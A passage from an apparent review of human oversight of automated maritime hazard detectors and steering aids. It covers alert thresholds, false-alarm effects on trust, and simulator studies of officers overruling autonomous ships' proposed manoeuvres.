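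The lenient setting prevents 0.75 misses a week but adds 17.9 false alarms, so it is better than the strict one only if a miss is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 200 times as bad, a week's errors are equivalent to 70 false alarms on the lenient setting and 202 on the strict one. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, perhaps because the boat is slow and the hazards are mostly driftwood, the totals are 22 on the lenient setting and 12 on the strict one.

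If a miss counts as 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for this detector is, in theory, a likelihood ratio of 1, which is lower than the lenient setting. It would give a hit rate of nearly 97% and 32 false alarms a week, and 13% of alerts would be true.

### When the skipper stops acting on alerts

The arithmetic so far assumes that the skipper acts on every alert. Suppose instead that 20 false alarms a week wear the skipper down, so that the skipper acts on only 60% of alerts under the lenient setting but 95% under the strict one. The skipper then acts on 2.85 hazards a week under the lenient setting and 3.8 under the strict one, which reverses the ranking. The lenient setting does at least as well as the strict one only if the skipper acts on at least 80% of its true alerts.

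The flip depends on the skipper ignoring true and false alerts equally often. A skipper who glances at the thermal image before dismissing an alert will mostly dismiss false ones, such as those set off by gulls. If all of the ignored 40% were false, the skipper would still respond to all 4.75 hazards flagged at the lenient setting. So false alarms should do the most damage when the person has no time to check an alert or nothing to check it against.

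Researchers call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect. In Wiczorek and Meyer's account, repeated false alarms lower people's trust in the system, and they then respond to alarms more slowly and less often. A skipper who ignores alerts may be judging by costs other than those assumed above. An alarm is more than a small nuisance to someone working a winch, and a true alert about a boat the skipper saw five minutes ago is no more useful than a false one. Under the assumed costs, ignoring a lenient alert can look irrational, because it costs 39 on average, given a 19% chance of losing 200, whereas acting on the alert costs at most 1.

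The theory distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a machine alerts, from reliance, which is staying passive when it is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends these terms partly because they describe what people do, whereas trust is a feeling that researchers can only infer. An ideal user's compliance would depend on the positive predictive value, and their reliance on the equivalent figure for silence, the share of tracks without an alert that are harmless.

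Under the lenient setting, about one in 3,900 tracks without an alert is a hazard, compared with about one in 1,000 under the strict setting. The lenient setting's alerts are less credible, though. By this standard, the skipper should be more willing to rely on the absence of an alert under the lenient setting and on an alert under the strict setting.

Real users are unlikely to separate compliance and reliance so neatly. The skipper hears 20 false alarms a week but would come across a miss only once a month, and only by noticing it. Knocton and colleagues attribute the greater harm from false alarms to how conspicuous they are. If the user also distrusts silence, they have to keep checking the raw data, and the machine saves no work. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ask in the subtitle of *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* whether false alarms are worse than misses. Some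 laboratory experiments have found that false alarms weaken both compliance and reliance. The size of the effect varies across driving studies. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed much the same despite different false-alarm rates.

Misses probably do harm because skippers come to rely on the system. A skipper who is used to the sea being empty when the screen is silent will look out less, and so is more likely to miss what the system misses. An unreliable alarm could even protect against this, because a skipper who ignores it keeps looking.

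Timing makes the choice of threshold harder. An earlier alert gives the skipper more time to respond, but the hazard is more likely to go away in that time. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* makes this point about cars, and it should apply at least as strongly to fishing boats, which stop and turn without warning. A fishing boat ten minutes from a collision may lift its gear and leave after eight. The detection was correct, but the skipper who responded to it may remember it as a false alarm.

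### A buzzer and an autopilot need different thresholds

Under decision support, a false alarm takes a few seconds of the watchkeeper's attention and may affect how they respond to later alarms. If the system steers the ship itself, a false alarm can cause an unnecessary manoeuvre. In open water, most such turns waste only a little time and fuel. In traffic, they can bring the ship towards another vessel and confuse that vessel's watchkeeper, who can see no reason for the change of course.

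Suppose that, with the same invented detector, a false alarm from the buzzer costs 1 as before, an unneeded turn costs 10, and a miss costs 200. With the buzzer, a miss costs as much as 200 false alarms, so the lenient setting is much better. With the autopilot, a miss costs only as much as 20 false alarms, which is below the break-even point of 24, so the strict setting is slightly better. The likelihood ratio needed for action rises from about 1 to about 10. If an owner connects an existing lookout camera to the autopilot without changing the camera's threshold, the ship will probably turn too often.

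Misses do more harm when nobody is on the bridge, which favors a lower threshold. If a watchkeeper is looking out and would spot half of the boats that the machine misses, each machine miss does half as much harm on average. Full autonomy therefore makes both false alarms and misses more harmful. Moving the threshold can't reduce both, so full autonomy needs a detector with a higher d′ than decision support does.

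Supervised autonomy falls between human decision and autonomous action. A false alarm takes up the officer's attention and, unless the officer cancels in time, also causes an unnecessary turn. An officer who repeatedly cancels false turns may also start cancelling by habit, and some of the machine's correct detections would then become misses.

Errors too small to count as false alarms can also affect a machine that steers. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, simulated a ship that avoided collisions by itself and added random errors to the other ship's reported position. They ran each situation 1,000 times at each level of error. In a crossing encounter, the average passing distance fell from 358 metres with perfect positions to about 330 metres once the typical error reached eight metres.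 In a head-on encounter, it fell only from 374 to about 365 metres. The ship also made more course changes of over ten degrees, although the COLREGs call for course changes to be few and obvious.

A loss of 28 metres is modest, and the simulation used a simplified avoidance program in calm, open water. Even with perfect data, the program made about seven such course changes in the crossing encounter, which the researchers think reflects a weakness of the program. They didn't test how the ship would respond to false targets. Still, a program that keeps recalculating its course can respond to every fluctuation, even an eight-metre error that an officer who hears a buzzer and looks up would hardly notice.

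### What a verifier can and cannot fix

A verifier between the machine and the skipper can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that in the invented week the verifier passes on 98% of the true alerts from the lenient setting and 5% of the false ones. The skipper then receives 4.66 true alerts and 1.0 false one, so 82% are true. If the skipper acts on 95% of them, he or she responds to 4.4 hazards a week, more than under either setting without a verifier after accounting for how often the skipper acts on alerts.

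The 5% may be too low. The false alerts that reach the verifier are the objects that looked most like boats to the program, and they may also look like boats to a verifier who sees the same thermal image. If 30% of them got through, the skipper would receive six false alerts a week, and fewer than half of the skipper's alerts would be true. A verifier serving 100 such boats would see about 2,500 alerts a week, four-fifths of them false, and could become as jaded as the skipper.

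This verifier can't recover a hazard that the machine misses. An alert reaches the skipper only if the machine raises it and the verifier passes it, so the combined hit rate is 95% × 98%, or 93%. Even a perfect verifier would raise that only to 95%, because the verifier never sees the other 5% of hazards. To catch those, the verifier would also have to review the 975 or so tracks on which the machine raised no alert. Those tracks contain one hazard every four weeks, and reviewing them at the same 5% error rate would add about 49 false alerts a week.

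Lowering the machine's threshold further would be a cheaper remedy, since the verifier now filters out most of the extra false alarms. At the setting with 32 false alarms a week, the verifier would pass on 4.74 true alerts and 1.6 false ones. However, a lower threshold doesn't help detect a boat that the sensor doesn't pick up at all.

When a watchkeeper is also looking out of the window, a hazard goes unnoticed only if both the machine and the person miss it. If the machine misses 5% of hazards and the watchkeeper misses 20%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But the watchkeeper has to deal with the machine's false alarms as well as any of their own.

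### When two imperfect lookouts beat one

Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much a person can gain from a machine that only alerts or stays silent. The ideal user neither obeys the machine nor ignores it. After an alert, the user should accept weaker evidence of their own before deciding that a hazard is there, and after silence they should demand stronger evidence. For a person with sensitivity d′H and a machine with d′M, the best possible joint sensitivity is roughly

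d′ = √(d′H² + d′M² − 0.3 × d′H × d′M)

The last term allows for what the user loses by getting a yes or no instead of the machine's full score.

Combining a person's judgment with a machine's gains little unless the two are about equally good. Two detectors with a d′ of 1 reach about 1.3 together, which raises the share of correct answers from 69% to 74% when half the cases are hazards. A person with a d′ of 1 and a machine with a d′ of 2 reach only 2.06, which improves on the machine alone by less than one percentage point. If the person gives a much better machine too little weight, the pair does worse than the machine alone, and if the person gives a poor machine too much weight, the pair does worse than the person alone.

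These figures are also upper limits, because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the machine have unrelated information. At sea, both often have trouble with the same boats, such as a low grey hull in haze, which is hard to see through either a camera or a window. If such hulls account for most misses, the watchkeeper and the machine might both miss 4% of hazards instead of the 1% calculated above. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this dependence as the rate at which both are wrong minus the rate expected if their errors were unrelated, which here is three percentage points. A buyer who knows only that the machine misses 5% and the crew 20% can't tell whether the rate at which both miss is closer to 1% or 4%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports, from tests of AI models on forecasting problems, that accuracy alone doesn't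 guarantee a gain from working together, and that current models don't naturally make the pattern of errors needed for one.

Overlap in what the person and the machine know causes more trouble when the person fails to allow for it. If an officer looks at the thermal image, sees the same bright patch that the program marked and concludes that two observers agree, the officer has counted one piece of evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this as mistaking agreement for independent confirmation. A radar echo from the same spot would be much better support.

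In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out when double-counting does harm. In their model, someone who correctly allows for the overlap and gives the machine its due weight never does worse than the person or the machine would alone. For someone who ignores the overlap and gives the machine full weight, the result depends on how much of the machine's evidence the person already has. If the person has half of it, the pair does better than either alone as long as the machine's capability, which is proportional to the square of d′, is below 1.62 times the person's. If the person has 90% of it, the machine's capability has to be between 0.80 and 1.07 times the person's. Below that range the person alone would do better than the pair, and above it the machine alone would.

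In practice, giving the AI too little weight may be a bigger problem than double-counting. When Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from people answering multiple-choice questions with an AI assistant, they found little overlap and could rule out that participants ignored it completely. The participants' larger mistake was to give the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. This result may not apply on a ship's bridge at night, where the officer and the program may be looking at the same picture.

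Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that a person and a machine should work together only when they use different information or different methods, and that otherwise the better of the two should do the job alone. For ships, this is a reason to give the officer a sensor that works when people can't see well, such as a thermal camera at night. But a skipper who is asleep or sorting fish also misses boats that would be obvious from the window, and a camera is no more likely to miss those boats than any others. So on a small fishing boat, even a machine that sees no better than a person could make quite different mistakes from the skipper.

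Much of this benefit depends on the person still forming an independent view. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* points out that AI assistance can leave people's overall accuracy unchanged while making them right more often when the AI is right and less often when it is wrong. A crew could therefore score as well as before on a test but be worse at finding the boats that the AI misses.

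## Laboratory experiments with imperfect detection and steering aids

In theory, a person and a machine that are equally good at spotting hazards should do clearly better together than either does alone. Psychologists have tested this with simplified versions of maritime tasks. In these experiments, the researchers know the right answer to every trial and decide when the machine errs, neither of which is possible on a working bridge.

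These experiments are less realistic than work at sea. Most participants are psychology students of about 20 who learned the task minutes earlier and take part for course credit. An encounter with another ship lasts half a minute, and mistakes harm no one. Knocton and colleagues, who ran one of these experiments, expect trained operators to notice an aid's errors sooner than novices do. Professional navigators, whose simulator studies are covered in the next section, also have their own habits and rules to weigh against a machine's advice.

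Hazards are also far more common in the laboratory than at sea. A mine-detection experiment may put a mine in half of the images, whereas *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* notes that real sonar operators often search a whole dataset without finding a threat. People miss more when targets are rare. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the displays, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth. Training doesn't remove the problem. In another study that Kunar cites, trained readers missed a cancer 30% of the time when researchers inserted it into their normal clinical work. The miss rates below are therefore probably too low for a night watch on an empty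 sea, and the experiments are more useful for comparing one arrangement with another.

### Mines in sonar images

The experiment by Knocton and colleagues comes close to the textbook case of two equally good detectors. Seventy adults looked at sonar images of the seabed and clicked on any mine they saw. The researchers had inserted artificial mines into half of the images. In some blocks of trials, an aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

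The aid was right on 83% of images and had a d′ of about 2 at both of its thresholds. With the stricter threshold, it raised false alarms on 12% of the mine-free images and missed 22% of the mines. With the more lenient threshold, it raised false alarms on 24% of the mine-free images and missed 10% of the mines. All participants worked with both thresholds, but the researchers told only half of them the false-alarm rate.

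Working alone, people classified 70% of images correctly in their first block and 84% in a later one. With the aid, they classified 81% correctly on the strict setting and 82% on the lenient one. Practised people, people with the aid, and the aid by itself were within three percentage points of one another. If the errors of person and machine had been unrelated, Meyer and Kuchar's formula would put the best possible joint result at about 90%, but the participants achieved none of that gain. They and the aid may have made errors on the same images, or they may have followed the aid at the wrong moments. Average scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

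The rise from 70% to 84% shows how easily practice can be mistaken for a benefit of automation. If the researchers had tested people without the aid only at the start, the aid would have appeared to add 11 or 12 points. The later unaided block is a fairer comparison, but participants did it after using the aid, so they had had less practice during at least some of the aided trials. The aid may therefore have been slightly more useful than the figures suggest. By d′, a stricter measure than raw accuracy, people did significantly worse with the lenient aid than in the later unaided block, and no differently with the strict one. A two-point gap in raw accuracy is weak evidence for preferring either setting.

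Doubling the aid's false-alarm rate had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted it, but telling them the rate increased their trust. Participants who hadn't been told the rate reported mines more readily when the aid did so more often, although mines were no more common. The informed group's criterion for reporting a mine hardly changed, but they were no more accurate at finding mines than the uninformed group.

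According to the script printed in the paper, participants on the high false-alarm setting heard that the system might detect fewer mines, when it actually detected more. This may be an error in the paper, but if the experimenters read the script as printed, the informed group received one true statement about the aid and one false one.

### Advice on which way to turn

*Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) tested an aid that recommended a manoeuvre, whereas a mine-detection aid only points out objects. Students steered a ship on a screen to avoid another one approaching from the right. They had learned that the rules of the road generally call for turning right, to pass behind the other ship. The aid was correct about 87% of the time and sometimes recommended turning left.

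The students followed the advice 71% of the time, and more often when it agreed with the rule (89%) than when it didn't (63%). When they followed it, they passed the other ship at more than twice the distance than when they rejected it. Because the students chose when to reject the advice, this difference doesn't isolate its effect. They may have rejected it in the harder encounters, or most of the rejections may have come from weaker navigators.

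*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments that extended the task. Each student played through 40 encounters on their own computer, 32 of which needed a turn. The aid gave its advice after 16 seconds. The student then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose either to hold course or to turn 15 or 30 degrees to either side. Students couldn't change speed. After each encounter, they received a score based on passing distance, efficiency and adherence to the rules.

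For the first experiment, with 72 students, the researchers changed the aid to weigh the rules as well as safety and efficiency, and told the students about this beforehand. Its advice was correct on 28 of the 32 turns. The students followed correct advice 82% of the time when it was to turn right and 61% when it was to turn left.

Pharmer and colleagues see the second figure as evidence that the explanation worked, because they put compliance with left-turn advice in the earlier study at 48%. But elsewhere in the same paper they put it at 63%, and compared with that figure, the explanation did not improve compliance. The two numbers may come from the two experiments that Wickens and colleagues ran, one of which already built the rules into the aid. Their own experiment also had no control group. Pharmer and colleagues compare different students using different versions of the aid, so they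 can't separate the effect of explaining the algorithm from the effect of changing it.

Reluctance to turn to port is also probably not a fault. Under the COLREGs, a ship that must give way to another on its starboard side should avoid crossing ahead of it if circumstances allow. The other watchkeeper will expect a turn to starboard and may act accordingly. The simulated ship didn't react to the student's actions in that way, and the aid's algorithm gave the rules only a third of the weight, so an officer who refused the same advice at sea might well be right.

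The second experiment, with 56 students, used a worse aid, which was correct on 24 of 32 turns. Its errors occurred in the harder encounters, where turning left or right would give nearly the same passing distance.

### A hostile ship among six

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), participants had to work out which of six ships on a screen was a threat. The researchers recruited 128 people online and analysed data from 126. Each participant moved their own ship step by step and watched how the others responded. One ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves, while the other five moved independently of it. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so a single suspicious move was weak evidence of hostility. After the first five moves, an aid highlighted the ship most likely to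 be hostile.

Without the aid, participants identified both the right ship and the right behaviour about half of the time. With it, they did so 75% of the time and needed 16 moves on average instead of 20. The aid picked the right ship 87% of the time. Part of the difference between 75% and 87% arises because participants also had to name the behaviour. They named it correctly in 93% of the cases where they had the right ship, so they must have found the ship about 81% of the time.

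People did much better with the machine's help than alone, but still worse than the machine by itself. Theory predicts this result when people give too little weight to a machine that is much better than they are.

In the last two trials, the researchers removed the aid. Accuracy dropped below its starting level, even though participants had practised much more by then. Two trials per person are weak evidence, and half an hour with an aid is unlikely to undo skills an officer has built up over years. Still, using the aid evidently hadn't taught participants to do the task without it.

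### What people achieved by overruling the aid

A person who can reject advice is useful if most of the advice they reject is wrong. We can check this roughly with the published averages. In the last column of the table, we generously assume that everyone who rejected wrong advice then made the right choice.

| | Advice that was correct | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right choices by person and aid, at most |
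|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | 87.5% | 72% | 68% | 67% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | 75% | 75% | 57% | 67% |
| Patton and colleagues | 87% | about 89% | 71% | 82% |

In all three experiments, more choices would have been correct if nobody had been able to overrule the aid. In the first steering experiment, students accepted wrong advice almost as often as correct advice. They did better in the second, where the aid erred more often and they had more chances to learn to recognize its errors. In the hostile-ship task, people rejected a wrong highlight in about 4% of trials and a correct one in about 9%.

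These numbers are discouraging for supervised autonomy, because a cancel button is only useful if people press it at the right time. But the participants had only the same screen as the aid, while an officer can also get independent evidence by looking out the window.

In the steering experiments, the "right" manoeuvre was the one that scored best on distance, efficiency and rules combined, which isn't always the one that keeps the ships furthest apart. In the first experiment, students who followed correct advice passed the other ship at an average of 61 pixels, against 32 for those who rejected it. In the second, students who followed wrong advice passed at 56 to 58 pixels, while those who correctly overruled it passed at about 21. The combined score could explain why wrong advice still kept the ships far apart, but it's hard to see why overruling it brought them so close together. Until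 this is explained, the experiments are better evidence of whether people follow advice than of whether following it makes ships safer.

### Explanations and confidence ratings

In the second steering experiment, half of the students saw a confidence rating next to each recommendation, which could help them tell good advice from bad. The rating made no significant difference to how often they followed correct or wrong advice, or to how far they passed from the other ship.

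The ratings weren't very informative, though, because they understated how much more reliable the advice was in easy encounters. They ran from 65–69% in the hardest encounters to 75–80% in the easiest, while the advice was correct in seven of the 12 hardest and all nine of the easiest. The 56 students, split into two groups, may also have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

A larger study of a related task had a similar result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, aided by recommendations that were correct 75% of the time. Some students also saw a label showing whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label showed lower confidence, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, and the two effects cancelled out. In signal detection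 terms, the label shifted their criterion but did not change their sensitivity.

In that study, participants decided faster and more accurately when they could see how the system had done its calculations, including how rain or other conditions would affect each vehicle. In the hostile-ship experiment, by contrast, half of the participants saw a line of text giving the aid's reasons, for example that a ship had shadowed them for 13 of the last 15 moves. They paused about half a second longer when the text first appeared, so they seem to have read it, but they were no more accurate and no better at rejecting wrong highlights.

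The difference may lie in what people could check in each explanation. The vehicle display showed the factors behind the choice, so a participant could find the one the system had got wrong. The line about shadowing summarised a pattern that participants could already see once the aid had pointed out the ship. On a bridge, a thermal image with the suspected boat outlined would be more like the vehicle display, and a sentence announcing a small vessel ahead would be more like the line about shadowing.

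Students followed the aid's advice less often as encounters became harder, from 81% of the time in the easiest to 73% in the middling ones and 64% in the hardest. Pharmer and colleagues had also expected students to rely on the aid more in harder encounters, where their own judgment was weakest. The researchers think that seeing the aid make errors reduced students' trust, and that students may have been overconfident about difficult cases. Some of this caution was reasonable, because the aid was less reliable in the hard encounters. Since difficulty and reliability changed together, the experiment can't show how people would use an aid that stayed reliable in hard encounters.

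### Trusting an aid and following it

People's stated trust in the steering aid only partly predicted how often they followed it, although researchers often use stated trust as a sign of what people will do. In the first steering experiment the correlation between trust and following the aid was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed it. In the second experiment the correlation was 0.59 with confidence ratings and 0.67 without, but even the higher correlation accounts for less than half of the variation. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a review of many experiments that found no significant correlation between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it.

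Trust and behavior did not always change together in these experiments. Among the uninformed participants in the mine experiment, the false-alarm rate affected what people did but not how much they trusted the aid. The explanations in the hostile-ship experiment raised trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, with no change in behavior.

The correlation is probably weak partly because trust was measured with one question at the end of a session, and such crude measurements make any correlation look smaller than it is. People also follow advice for reasons unrelated to trust, such as being too busy to check it. Either way, a survey in which crews say they trust a lookout system is poor evidence that they will turn the ship when it alerts them, and a sceptical crew may still act on its alerts.

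### Do false alarms harm trust more than misses?

Many researchers have assumed that false alarms reduce trust more than misses do, mainly because false alarms are more conspicuous. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference comes from the type of error or from how noticeable it is. Their 68 participants monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to raise false alarms. When the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable, both reduced trust by similar amounts.

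Participants still responded differently to the two kinds of aid, as an ideal user would. They acted on alerts more often when the aid was prone to misses, and when it gave no alert, they more often took no action if it was prone to false alarms.

The mine experiment also found no effect of the false-alarm rate on trust, but this is weaker evidence because participants received no feedback during the main trials and so often could not tell that a rectangle was false.

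False alarms look much more harmful in driving experiments. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested warning beeps on drivers who were watching dashcam videos and had to locate a hazard. When the system missed a fifth of the hazards but never raised a false alarm, the beeps made drivers faster, by roughly 0.4 seconds if they came half a second before the hazard. In a second experiment the system also raised false alarms, and the benefit disappeared, even for the group whose system was right in 80% of the videos. However, only half of the videos in the second experiment contained a hazard, whereas all of those in the first did, so a beep there could never mislead anyone.

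*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an opposite case, in which student pilots flew a simulated course while an alert system monitored for other aircraft. As the system became more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less but flew better. The researchers concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because systems that miss conflicts appear to be harmful.

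These studies measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. False alarms fairly consistently make people respond less to alerts. Whether they also damage trust more than misses do seems to depend on whether people notice both kinds of error, and their effect on overall performance depends on what else the person has to do. Crews at sea rarely notice both kinds equally, so false alarms will probably harm trust more on a bridge than they did in the drone experiment, even if they are not inherently more damaging than misses.

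An unreliable aid may also reduce trust in reliable ones. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones at once. When one drone's collision-avoidance aid was unreliable, they also trusted and used the other drone's aid less, although it was perfectly reliable. If bridge crews react in the same way, a cheap camera that gives false alarms for gulls could make them slower to respond to a good radar alarm beside it.

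### Looking first, then seeing the machine's answer

A designer can also change when the person sees the machine's output. Kunar tested this with medical images, but the question applies to any detection aid. Students with no medical background searched mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer, with the help of an aid that drew red boxes around suspicious areas. In one condition, the boxes appeared with the image. In the other, the students searched the image and gave an answer before seeing the boxes, then answered again.

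The students missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared immediately and 21% when they appeared afterwards, with no significant increase in false alarms. The advantage of showing the boxes afterwards came from cases in which the aid had marked the wrong place. A box shown from the start attracts attention, and students who have looked at it may not search the rest of the image properly.

When the aid was right, students missed 11% of the cancers if they saw the box after answering and 6% if they saw it immediately, perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given. The best order depends on how accurate the aid is. This one marked only 60% of the cancers correctly. With one that marked 95%, wrong boxes would be so rare that, on these figures, showing the boxes immediately would probably catch more cancers.

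Making the second look compulsory also matters. In a separate experiment, Kunar let students decide whether to see the boxes after their own search, and they asked for them on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

Someone reviewing catch footage ashore could easily count the fish before seeing the program's count. A watchkeeper can't do the same with an alert, because an alert is useful mainly when it comes before the watchkeeper has noticed anything. But a bridge system could sound the alert, let the watchkeeper look at the radar and the sea, and only then display the turn it proposes. With a boat ten minutes ahead, a 20-second delay would matter little.

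## Navigators in ship simulators, and what they say

Trained navigators are better equipped to judge a machine's proposal than the students in the laboratory experiments were. They know the collision rules and how slowly a ship turns. In a full-mission simulator, which is a mock-up bridge with working controls, they can also check the proposal against radar, an electronic chart and a projected view of the sea. Researchers can still insert bad proposals and replay the same traffic for everyone, so they can count how often people overrule the machine when they should.

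### One or two minutes to take over

A Norwegian experiment comes close to a direct test of supervised autonomy. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes the seven participants as deck officers in the last year of their training, all with at least two years at sea. The researchers told them they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships. The participants knew where the ships were but not what was happening around each one. When a ship needed attention, the participant went to the simulator bridge, where a chart showed the planned route and a proposed detour. The autopilot would start the detour after one to two minutes unless the participant took over.

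All eight scenarios took place in Storfjorden, a fjord three to four nautical miles wide that coastal ferries cross every half hour. The researchers based them on difficult encounters from a set of 1,010 real ferry crossings. The participant's ship was a manoeuvrable 80-metre container vessel. An experienced navigator had drawn the proposed routes, four of them deliberately sub-optimal, and no AI was involved. The participants didn't know this. Three experts independently judged whether each proposal called for an intervention.

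The participants needed to take over in 28 of the 56 runs. They did take over 28 times, but often in the wrong runs. They let a poor proposal go ahead as often as they overruled a good one, at least seven times each. Sensitivity (the share of needed interventions that they made) was therefore equal to specificity (the share of good proposals that they left alone), and neither can have been higher than 75%. Always intervening, or never intervening, would have been right in half of the runs.

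The participants differed a great deal in how readily they took over. One took over in seven of the eight scenarios, overruling all four poor proposals but also three of the four good ones. Another took over only twice and so missed at least two of the poor ones. In signal detection terms, the participants set very different thresholds when looking at the same chart and traffic. A company that puts a person in charge of an override therefore doesn't know how readily that person will use it.

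In one scenario, all seven participants correctly intervened. In another, five of the seven intervened although the proposal was sound. The traffic was confusing because a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship when it should have held its course under the COLREGs. Two of the five needless interventions brought the ships into a close-quarters situation. Interviews afterwards showed that the participants responsible had not noticed this and believed they had understood the situation and acted adequately.

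So an override can create a danger as well as remove one, and the balance depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a supervisor with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% watches a more accurate system, which makes a poor proposal in five of every 100 difficult encounters. The supervisor will catch about four of the five poor proposals and needlessly override about 24 of the 95 good ones. If more than about one in six of those needless overrides does as much harm as a poor proposal would have done, the ship would be safer without the supervisor. Supervisors would probably intervene less once they learned that the system was usually right, but they would then also miss more of its errors.

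The test was harder than most of a supervisor's work because the researchers chose difficult encounters, and participants did well in the simple ones. The researchers suggest that if further studies identify the situations that people supervise well, ships could use supervised autonomy in those situations, including leaving the bridge unattended for limited periods. None of the poor proposals would have caused a collision, so a participant who let one go ahead accepted only a worse route. A plainly dangerous proposal might have been easier to spot.

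Several participants said they had taken over to carry out the proposed manoeuvre at once instead of waiting for the autopilot to begin, so some of the needless interventions were not really disagreements. Acting at once is reasonable under the COLREGs, which call for early action. The system started the manoeuvre only when a deadline passed, and a button to start it immediately would have let participants act early without taking the controls. The quickest participant took over after 15 seconds.

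### Thinking that one understands the system

The researchers expected that people who felt they understood the system would judge it more accurately, but they found no clear connection. Participants who said the proposals were easy to understand were no more accurate than the others, and those who found them hard to understand did not clearly intervene more often. With only seven participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate connection. Still, the two participants who caused close-quarters situations without knowing it show the risk of treating operators' own reports of understanding as a safety check.

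The questionnaire answers that Madsen and colleagues published are consistent with this. On scales from 0 to 100%, participants gave average ratings of 58% for the system's trustworthiness, 59% for their understanding of its reasoning, and 44% for their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions. Two of the seven participants said that none of the suggestions had been misleading, although the researchers had designed half of them to be sub-optimal.

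One proposed route was drawn correctly but misled participants. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and the route passed behind the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. On the chart, it looked to participants like a turn to port across the bows of both, because the line showed where the ship would go but not where the other ships would be when it got there. All seven participants asked for a function that would run the situation forward. Three wanted the system to mark which ships it had taken into account, and four wanted to know which rules it had applied.

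Marking the ships seems the most useful of these for catching a detection error. If the system has missed a fishing boat, its proposed route will look sensible to an officer who doesn't know the boat was left out of the calculation. With a chart that marks only the ships the system has detected, the officer can compare those ships with the view from the window.

### Gamers, navigators and 20 seconds

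Handovers are a weak point in supervised autonomy. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. The reasons a handover goes well or badly are harder to establish, because time pressure, boredom and workload usually occur together.

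Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, varied five conditions independently in a simulator to separate their effects. Each of the 32 participants dealt with a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them, and a takeover, in which they had to detect the event and take control without being asked.

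| Condition | The two versions | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group did better |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Minor, though monitoring time affected boredom |
| Vessels to supervise | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse without it |

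Veitch and colleagues' participants did worse with only three vessels, which matters for the business case for remote operation because it depends on one person looking after several ships. Other studies have only asked people to imagine doing this while they handled one ship at a time. The participants in the Norwegian fjord were nominally responsible for eight ships, and Christensen and colleagues asked the five people who took over their research ferry to imagine being captain of ten.

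The time windows are short for a merchant ship, and the shorter one leaves an operator almost no time to think after regaining control. If a designer can choose, this experiment supports using the 60-second warning, though warning earlier also produces more false alarms.

It is more surprising that gamers did as well as navigators. Perhaps the simulated task rewarded reading a screen quickly and controlling a joystick or lever steadily, so that knowing how other ships behave gave navigators little advantage. The experiment may also have been too small to find a difference. It had 32 participants, as many as there are combinations of five conditions with two versions each, so an even split would leave 16 gamers and 16 navigators. With groups of that size, the experiment could miss even a fairly large advantage for one group. This evidence is too weak to justify recruiting remote operators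 from gaming forums.

The finding on boredom also needs caution. Participants watched for half an hour, whereas a real watch lasts several hours. They also probably expected something to happen because they were in an experiment, unlike an officer after weeks of quiet nights at sea. The experiment shows that 30 minutes of inactivity need not ruin an intervention, but not whether a person can stay ready through a whole watch, which the MASS Code assumes is possible.

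### Displays that explain the manoeuvre

When supervisors can't tell a machine's good proposals from its bad ones, the usual remedy is transparency, which means giving them information about the machine's detections, planned actions or uncertainty. Researchers judge transparency mostly by its effect on situation awareness, which has three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

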